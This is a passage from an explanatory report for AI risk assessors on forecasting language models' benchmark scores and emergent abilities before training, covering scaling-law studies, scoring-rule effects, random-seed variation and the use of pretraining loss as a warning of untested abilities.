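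The first equation requires the model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, which don't exist before it is trained. The developer has to estimate them with the second equation, using smaller members of the same family. If the planned model is the first of a new family, θ and v are unknown, and the developer again has to train a ladder of smaller models. Ruan and colleagues describe the method as suited mainly to studying what happens after pretraining.

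Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast something slightly different, the score that a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They gathered results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, and placed it so that only one model in fifty scores above it:

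attainable score = y₀ + H/(1 + e^(−(m + n · log C)))

The constants y₀ and H set the bottom and the height of the curve, and m and n set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's training compute, the attainable scores were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a curve lasts by fitting it to models from one period, typically three months, and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. More newer models than intended scored above the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser degree, in instruction following, at least in the earliest comparison. Developers were getting higher scores from the same compute, so an assessor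 who relied on an old curve would have underestimated what newer models could score.

The check covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a much larger model. Even within that range, compute helped less than one might expect. The S-shaped curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that gave every model the same limit regardless of compute. The method is still useful for testing a developer's own forecast. If a developer expects its model to score far below what others have reached with the same compute, it should explain why.

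### How many tasks follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues plotted models' scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues against the models' loss. Scores improved in a way they call predictable on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%.

They call a task "predictable" if its points lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They give no numerical limit for "close". They also did not hold out the larger models and try to forecast their scores, so the 39% is the share of tasks that meet this definition, not the share of forecasts that came true.

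A straight line did not fit the other 28 tasks, for different reasons. On some, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell as models grew. Others had noisy scores or no trend. On the rest, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply along an S-shaped curve. A logistic curve could in principle describe these, so a few of the failures come from the choice of a straight line. But a developer whose small models are all on the flat part of the curve cannot tell where scores will start to rise.

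Lourie and colleagues also show how much a two-step forecast depends on the text chosen for measuring the loss. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different collections of web text fell on one curve when the team measured loss on web text, but on two separate curves when it measured loss on program code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which training collection looked better.

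Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, which used different models and test software, and three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the second study, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. The CommonsenseQA difference should worry an assessor more, because a developer can widen the range by training more models, but a forecast for one version of a test may not apply to another.

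### How wrong answers spoil the signal

Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why such scores are harder to forecast than the loss. The test software computes a score in several steps:

1. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written.
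2. It turns the logarithm back into a probability.
3. It divides this probability by the total for all the answers on offer, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. It marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

Scaling laws describe the first quantity well. At the third step the wrong answers come in, and scaling laws for the correct answer contain no information about them. An invented example with four options shows what can happen:

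| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 4% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 1% | 1% |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has learned something, since it gives the correct answer twice the probability that the smaller model did, and its loss is lower. It has also learned which kinds of words suit the question, and this has raised the probability of one wrong answer even more. As a result, its answer is marked wrong, although the smaller model's was marked right.

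Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the link between compute and results, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They scored each question by how closely the models' results followed their compute, where 1 means that more compute always gave a better result. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions scored above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The second step left this share unchanged because it keeps the models in the same order. The third step cut it to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong cut it further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

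Replacing right-or-wrong marks with a smoother score does not solve this problem. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from putting 100% on the correct answer. It tracks compute no better than the correct answer's share of the probability across the answer choices, because both depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting those probabilities as well.

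These figures describe single questions, while a benchmark score averages results over hundreds or thousands of them. If some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, much of the noise cancels out. This helps explain how Krajewski's forecasts could succeed on ARC-Challenge, the main example of the problem. The noise does not cancel when larger models tend to choose the same kind of wrong answer throughout a test.

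### Attempts to do better in 2026

If no single formula suits every task, a developer could train a program on past runs to learn how scores change during training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 144 published runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, including their scores on 66 tasks throughout training. The network forecasts the rest of a new run from its first part. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though only the logistic curves were given the true later loss.

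The network also gives a range with each forecast. The actual score fell inside its 80% range 77.6% of the time, so the ranges were only slightly too narrow. The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a design that was not in its training data, where the error of the logistic curves rose about fourfold. Its forecasts for BoolQ were still off by more than 5 points.

However, the network needs the scores from the first 20% of the run it is forecasting, which an assessor can't have before training starts. Most of the improvement seems to come from these early scores, since the network kept about 90% of its advantage when Hu and colleagues gave it only the scores and no losses. A developer could use the method partway through training to detect that a score is heading for an unexpected value and to refine an assessment made beforehand, but the method can't replace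 that assessment.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a better intermediate measure for predicting scores from compute. They show the model a solution written by an expert, human or AI, and record how well the model would have predicted each word. For example, they count how often the expert's next word is among the model's five most likely ones, weighting some words more than others. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the right next step a high probability, so this measure can rise while the score stays at zero.

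To test the new measure as a forecasting tool, Patel and colleagues followed one training run of a model with 7 billion parameters. They used results up to step 80,000 to forecast the scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measure gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, but on two of the others it missed by 5 and 7 points where a simpler method was almost exactly right. This forecast also uses the early part of the run it predicts, and Patel and colleagues have not shown that the same curves carry over from small models to a large one.

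Another of their experiments does apply before training. They used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how 25 training datasets would rank by the benchmark performance of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. A developer could use this method to predict which data will produce the better model, but not what that model will score.

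### Why the studies seem to disagree

It looks as though one group of researchers has shown that scores are predictable and another that they are not. The studies measured different things:

| Study | Tasks | Training data | Distance of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 common benchmarks, without runs near chance | One mixture and one recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error of 2.0 points |
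| Ruan and colleagues | 4 tasks with sudden jumps | Different for each of 21 families | From smaller to larger existing models | Typical error of 6 to 11 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 benchmarks | Different for each developer | The next period, with no more compute | Limit held on 4 benchmarks |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tasks | Several collections of web text | None | Close fit on 18 tasks |
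| Schaeffer and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, question by question | Different for each family | None | Link with compute weakens at each step |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Krajewski's twelve benchmarks are popular partly because models make steady progress on them, and Krajewski's team dropped the runs in which models still scored near chance. Lourie's 46 tasks include many on which small models learn little. A developer can therefore expect an error of a few points on a task that already shows a clear trend, but can't assume that a given task will show one.

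Forecast accuracy also depends on control over the training data. Krajewski's team kept the data and recipe fixed, as a developer with its own model ladder can. When they trained the same kind of model on a different mixture, C4, it did no better than guessing on programming and mathematics. Researchers who compare published models can't control the training data, so their forecasts have larger errors.

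None of the studies of small models tests an extrapolation as long as the developer of a very large model would want. An average error of 2 points at 6.7 times the compute can't be used to estimate the error at 300 times, the factor that Marin's loss forecast covered. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score spanned a factor of 1,000, but only for problems that its small models sometimes solved.

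A broad score is easier to forecast than the narrower scores that make it up. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. In Krajewski's results, a model's sociology score tracked its overall score almost perfectly (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match), but its college chemistry score tracked it only loosely (0.40). A developer could forecast the overall MMLU score accurately and still have a poor idea of how well the model will do in chemistry, which is what an assessor worried about chemical weapons would want to know.

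### What an assessor should ask to see

All of these studies used ordinary benchmarks, such as school science, everyday reasoning, mathematics and short programs. None of them forecast a score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Tests of that kind often have few questions, and small models may fail every one, which are the conditions under which the methods work worst. An assessor should therefore treat a forecast for a dangerous ability as unproven until the developer has shown that its method works on that test, and should ask for:

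- The score of every ladder model on every task, next to the score for guessing. If the whole ladder is guessing, the developer has no forecast for that task and should write that down instead of a low number.
- The errors of a trial forecast for the ladder's largest models, and how many times more compute those used than the models in the fit. If the planned model lies much further beyond the ladder than that, the error range should be wider.
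- The list of tasks that the developer chose before fitting any curves, including those for which no curve worked.
- The exact version of each test, with the prompt, the number of answer options and the scoring software. One release of the software behind Gadre's results had wrong answers in its key for a test of social reasoning.
- Whether the forecast is for the model straight after pretraining or after post-training. Zhang's results show a wide gap between the two in mathematics and in following instructions, and a small one in general knowledge.
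- A range for each score, set against any level at which the company has promised to act. If extra safeguards start at 65% and the forecast is 60%, an error as large as Krajewski's on school maths would be enough to cross the line, and the developer should prepare the safeguards before training.

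## Judging whether an ability could appear suddenly

If every small model scores zero on a test, an assessor has no trend to extend, and the planned model could either score zero or pass. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how often large models gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of, and whether these sudden gains come from the models or from how people score them. An assessor has to settle this separately for each ability, because the answer determines whether it is worth asking the developer for a better forecast.

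### What Wei and colleagues claimed

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of score against compute, such an ability shows up as a flat line at the level of guessing, followed by a climb. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Training compute |
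|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Doing better on maths problems by writing out the reasoning | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

On the word-meaning test, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame, and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later beat guessing without that change, using a much larger model of the same general design as GPT-3. An impact assessment written between the two results could have wrongly concluded, on credible technical grounds, that the ability would not appear.

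Wei and colleagues claimed only that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating smaller models' scores. They left open whether other evidence could predict them, and they hoped that further research would make prediction possible. They also did not think that an ability requires a fixed amount of compute. Many of their examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On 14 of those tests, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had not. Better training data may explain the difference. So even if no existing model below a certain size can do something, a future model of that size might.

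The type of task is not much of a guide either. Two members of the team sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which ones improved suddenly. Arithmetic, the classic example, had a fairly low share of sudden jumps, while analogies and word meanings had some of the highest shares.

As with GPT-3, some of the suddenness may come from gaps in size between the models. DeepMind trained no version of Gopher between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger of those two models took about 40 times as much compute to train as the smaller.

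### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task takes n steps, one mistake ruins the result, and the model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went. Then

chance of success = pⁿ

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

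| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01% | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The loss per step, −ln p, roughly halves from each row to the next, much as a scaling law would predict for increasingly large models. The number of wrong steps also falls steadily. Yet the chance of completing the task stays close to zero for two rows and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this jump. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would almost certainly score zero, and the model in the second row probably would too.

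Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When the team instead counted how many changes each of the same answers needed to become correct, the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance.

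Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 scoring rules produced jumps. Two rules accounted for over 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand: marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong, and requiring an exact match with the correct text. That share means little by itself, since it would be unremarkable if most tasks used one of those two rules. The other 8% are not proven jumps in ability either, because the rules that produced them may not be smooth.

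A better test is to change the scoring rule while keeping the tasks and models the same. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Changing the rule also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, models that read handwritten characters improved gradually under one rule, but appeared to improve suddenly under another that gave credit only for getting a whole set right.

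Some jumps will also appear by chance, because anyone who searches enough graphs for a sudden rise will find one. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes 88,000 combinations to search (the paper gives the total as around a million).

The paper concludes that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the experiments support the paper's narrower claim.

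### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already examined the scoring rule in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, the loss on the correct answers had been improving while the scores were still flat, which supports Schaeffer's explanation. But on three tasks with written answers, scores jumped under every rule BIG-Bench offered, including rules that give partial credit. This is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems, because Schaeffer's simulations show that two common partial-credit rules, BLEU and ROUGE, also turn small differences in error rate into large differences in score. A better counterexample is the task of converting text from the phonetic alphabet, where even the loss bends sharply at one model size, as Wei points out in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*.

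A smooth score can also improve when the model has learned nothing useful. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that puts 100% on a blind guess scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it knows no more answers. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this in LaMDA, whose larger versions gave less extreme probabilities. The loss on the wrong answers fell along with the loss on the right ones, and the two separated only at a certain size.

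Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the best evidence that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against loss rather than model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school maths problems and general exams in both languages, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

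For the two exam benchmarks, the team repeated the analysis with smoother measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but was still no better than the 0.75 a model gets by spreading its probability evenly across the options.

Du and colleagues found that improvement started suddenly, when the loss fell below the threshold, but was gradual from then on. A developer testing checkpoints would therefore have had some warning, but one relying on a ladder of smaller models might have had none. The team's 28 smaller models, which had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens, all scored close to chance on those four benchmarks.

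The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to models trained on different text or with a different tokenizer, and nobody can know where a threshold is until someone has trained a model past it.

### A smooth score has to be available beforehand

After a score jumps, researchers can usually find another measure that was rising all along. That measure helps with an impact assessment only if the developer chooses it before training and shows how to convert it into the score that matters. Wei raised this objection in 2023, having seen no substantial evidence that anyone could forecast exact-match or multiple-choice scores from smoother ones. Forecasts by Krajewski and others have since answered it for common benchmarks on which small models already beat guessing, but it still applies where small models do no better than guessing.

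In arithmetic, the smoother measure is easy to find because each digit is a separate part of the answer. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that nobody knows how to divide many real tasks into predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the right one. In Wei's example, 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to the truth than −2.591 but just as useless. Many harms work the same way. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a database has stolen nothing. If the steps are equally hard, raising the reliability of each from 63% to 93% raises the chance of success from 1% to about 50%. Even if that change is gradual, the victims face a new threat. Schaeffer's argument can help an assessor see such a change coming, but it is no reason to expect less harm from it.

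The ten-step formula can be inaccurate because real mistakes are not independent and people can correct them. If an attacker notices each failed step and can retry it once, the reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. An assessor should therefore check whether the test allowed the retries a real user would have.

### The same recipe can give different abilities

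Most graphs in this debate show one training run for each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed. In a February 2026 revision, they argue that many jumps reflect a gradual change in the odds that a model will gain the ability.

In one of their tasks, models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 models at each size. At the smallest sizes, all of them failed. At many of the larger sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with one group doing well and the other barely managing the task. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score both rose gradually. But the most common result, which a developer with a single run is likely to see, jumped from low to high.

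A similar experiment with counting used 250 seeds. As model size increased, the score jumped suddenly for some seeds and followed an almost straight line for others. Over part of the range, the average score fell as the models got wider because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

The clusters remained when the team measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. For addition, successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, or with two attention heads (the components that let a model draw on earlier text) in each layer. Most runs succeeded only in much larger models.

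Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models many times over. Instead they took Qwen2.5, a family of finished models from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced parts of the last layers with random values, and continued the training on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU. With up to 80 seeds for each setting, the results for the version with half a billion parameters were:

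| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores on the MMLU test |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most models near zero |
| 10% | One cluster near zero, another at 25% (the level of guessing) or above |
| Over 20% | All models around the level of guessing or above |

With the 10% mixture, a model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at about the level of guessing or higher. This ability was modest. Models scoring near zero had mostly failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about how models pick up a format than about how they acquire knowledge. The result for the loss matters more broadly, because the models' loss on MMLU answers fell into clusters while their overall training loss formed a single smooth hump. Even with a perfect forecast of the training loss, the developer could not have predicted which cluster a model would land in.

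Results can vary more among models with more capacity. In an experiment on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in fully pretrained language models. It studied Pythia, a public family of models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to repeat a string from earlier in the text. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied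 between seeds.

This jump did not depend on the scoring rule either. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads that had learned which parts of the text to attend to. When they copied the new patterns of 16 such heads into the checkpoint from just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

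Those tests used a single example of each task. Scores on other examples of the same task jumped at different moments, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. This may be one reason benchmark scores can rise smoothly even though a model learns each item abruptly.

The evidence comes from simple tasks and models far smaller than today's leading ones, which are too expensive to train dozens of times. In both studies, larger models usually succeeded more reliably, and results varied most at sizes where an ability was just becoming common. Luck might therefore matter less at the scale of commercial models, but it could still matter for abilities that the planned model would be among the first to have, which are the ones an assessor worries about most.

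### What one training run can tell an assessor

Suppose five model sizes gain an ability with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes at every size above it. The ability would then seem to appear suddenly, even though its probability rises in equal steps. If the developer retrained all five models with new random seeds, the jump would often appear at a different size.

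One training run's failure to produce an ability is also weak evidence that the next run will fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failed run is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, three with a rate of up to 63%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. Marin's ladder uses three seeds at most sizes, which is unusually thorough for loss forecasts, but three failures would not rule out an ability that half of all runs would gain.

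An average score can hide the chance of a sudden jump. If a planned model has a 40% chance of gaining an ability and would then score 80%, and otherwise would score zero, its expected score is 32%, which is far from either possible result. An assessment that reported only the 32% might place the model safely below a limit of 50%, when it has a 40% chance of going far above it. The assessor should report the probability of gaining the ability separately from the likely score if the model gains it. Because the result can differ between training runs, testing one finished model also doesn't show that another, trained later with the same recipe and a new seed, will lack the ability.

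### A procedure for deciding

For each ability that matters to the assessment, the assessor can ask the developer to work through these steps with its ladder models:

1. Enlarge the test. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success.
2. Score the parts of the task as well as the whole. The developer should choose the measure before looking at the largest ladder models and compare every result with blind guessing.
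3. Make a trial forecast. The developer uses the smaller models' partial scores to predict how often the largest ladder models will complete the whole task, then checks the prediction.
4. Repeat some of the runs with new seeds, above all at the sizes where scores begin to move.

If a jump remains, the developer should also vary the prompt and look at separate parts of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger when the jump persists under these checks and when researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

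The results then point to one of three conclusions:

| Conclusion | Evidence | What to write in the assessment | What to do before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable under a better metric | Partial scores improve steadily, and the trial forecast for the whole task is close | A forecast score for the whole task, with a range | Prepare safeguards for the top of the range |
| Predictable only as a probability | Runs with different seeds form clusters, and the share of successes changes steadily with size | The chance of gaining the ability, and the likely score if the model does | Prepare for success, unless its chance is negligible given the possible harm |
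| Not predictable from the evidence at hand | All ladder models are guessing on every measure, the trial forecast fails, or there are too few runs to tell | "Unknown", with the tests tried and the size of the largest model tested | Prepare for the ability to appear, and plan tests at checkpoints |

An attack on a computer network might need ten steps. If three ladder models get 40%, 60% and 80% of the steps right, the developer can extend that trend to about 90% for a model one rung larger and forecast that it will complete all ten steps in roughly a third of attacks. If five runs of the largest ladder model produce two that often complete the attack and three that never do, the developer needs more seeds and has to forecast a probability. If no model gets past the first step, the developer has no trend to extrapolate.

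Whether an ability looks predictable depends on the evidence as much as on the ability, so a larger ladder of models or a better test can change the conclusion. Until a developer has produced that evidence, "unknown" is the right entry. A developer who claims that an ability is predictable should be able to show a forecast that could have turned out wrong, because it is easy to find a smooth curve after seeing the results.

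## Using the loss as a warning of untested abilities

Assessors can mark an ability as "unknown" only if someone has thought of it. Before GPT-3, few people would have listed the ability to learn a task from a handful of examples. Assessors can forecast a planned model's loss without such a list, because loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. If models with equal loss have similar abilities, a planned model whose forecast loss is much lower than any existing model's may have abilities that nobody has tested for.

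### When equal loss means similar abilities

The main evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025), which found that when two models learn from the same pretraining data and reach similar losses, they also do about equally well on other tasks, even if their developers trained them differently. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and write that it holds across changes in model size, hyperparameters, architecture and even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It also covers abilities that are hard to predict in advance.

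Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the relation with a shifted power law, which has the general form

loss on a test = K · (training loss − E₁)ᵏ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values the two losses can reach, and K and k set the slope and bend of the curve. A developer fits these constants using small models. They apply to only one pretraining dataset, and changing the dataset has the largest effect on the curve.

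The data matters so much because the loss is an average. Suppose half of the text used to measure it is program code and half is chemistry. A model with a loss of 0.6 on the code and 2.0 on the chemistry has the same average, 1.3, as a model with losses of 0.9 and 1.7. The first model is probably better at programming, while the second would probably be more useful to someone making a poison. Models trained on the same mixture tend to improve at both subjects together, so their average losses show roughly how far each model has progressed.

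Even when models are trained on the same data, similar losses don't always mean similar abilities. In Zhao's experiments with random seeds, the performance of models with nearly the same overall loss fell into separate clusters on exam questions.

### Thirteen models on one scale

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the whole industry use the loss to track progress (Pachocki, 2026). The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Pachocki thinks that most other AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. On this view, progress in compression is the main source of surprising new abilities.

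Pachocki published the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of 13 base models (models as they stand after pretraining) that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

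| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | OpenAI's newest models |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Expected: further "transformative capabilities" of an unknown kind |

These small differences in prediction came with large differences in ability. According to Stanciuc, successive drops in loss brought fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems.

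Pachocki extrapolated the last row from recent progress and does not know what the new abilities will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as adding that "we may not be testing for them today". The extrapolation is the only basis for treating this range as a threshold. A loss of 0.69 is simply what a model would have if it gave every correct token a probability of one half.

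According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki effectively concedes this for the next range of losses. This leaves the claim that another fall of about 0.07 will bring something new, because earlier falls did. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. A fair test would also count the times when the loss fell without any surprising abilities appearing, or when they appeared without a fall.

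### How soon the next range could arrive

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. METR left out OpenAI's newest model, which was unreleased at the time.

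Dividing the remaining distance by the rate gives the time that a developer would need to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range:

| Rate of fall | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.69 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.156 a year | 4.6 months | 5.4 months | 6.2 months |

The interval is counted from the first model at 0.76, so some of it may already have passed. Evaluators would have had about three years to invent new tests at the old rate, but they would have much less time at the new one, because training takes up most of the interval. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. The run that reaches 0.69 might therefore have to start about six to ten weeks after the 0.76 model arrives, and an assessment before training would have to be done in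 that time.

The faster rate is uncertain because it depends on the few models OpenAI released in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times the old rate, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate was 0.022, reaching 0.69 would take about four to ten months.

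gw also offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its founders, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep fall could then be a backlog clearing, helped by computing power that OpenAI had not yet been able to use. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that METR should have considered it.

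If gw is right, a long-run average is a better guide than the recent rate. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model with a loss of 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.69 in one and a half to two years. But if AI is now speeding up research on pretraining, the faster recent rate could continue or increase. Mowshowitz expects progress in capabilities to keep accelerating.

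Anthropic's figures only partly settle this. In reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the contrast may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling, which fits gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI. An assessor should therefore plan for five months as a real possibility, without assuming that the loss will keep falling so fast.

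### Code, small samples and tokenizers

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might also be partly due to how the loss is measured. OpenAI measures its loss on code, and recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so they could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this concern on 19 models whose weights anyone can download. The paper measured their losses on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the main result. This is reassuring about code in general, but less so about OpenAI's codebase, which is a single source with its own conventions. Each mixture contained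 three datasets, and the correlation between single datasets was not always as strong.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small. Every model predicted the same passages, so a few unusually hard ones would raise all 13 losses, and their effect would largely cancel out when the models are compared. A small set is a bigger problem if it is unrepresentative, because a model might then improve far more on the kind of code it contains than on other code. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

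Companies use different tokenizers, which makes their models' losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 760 for each model. If one tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model has a loss of 0.76 per token and the second 0.58. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead solves this. If the document has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.19 per character. Ivanov also adjusted for tokenizers.

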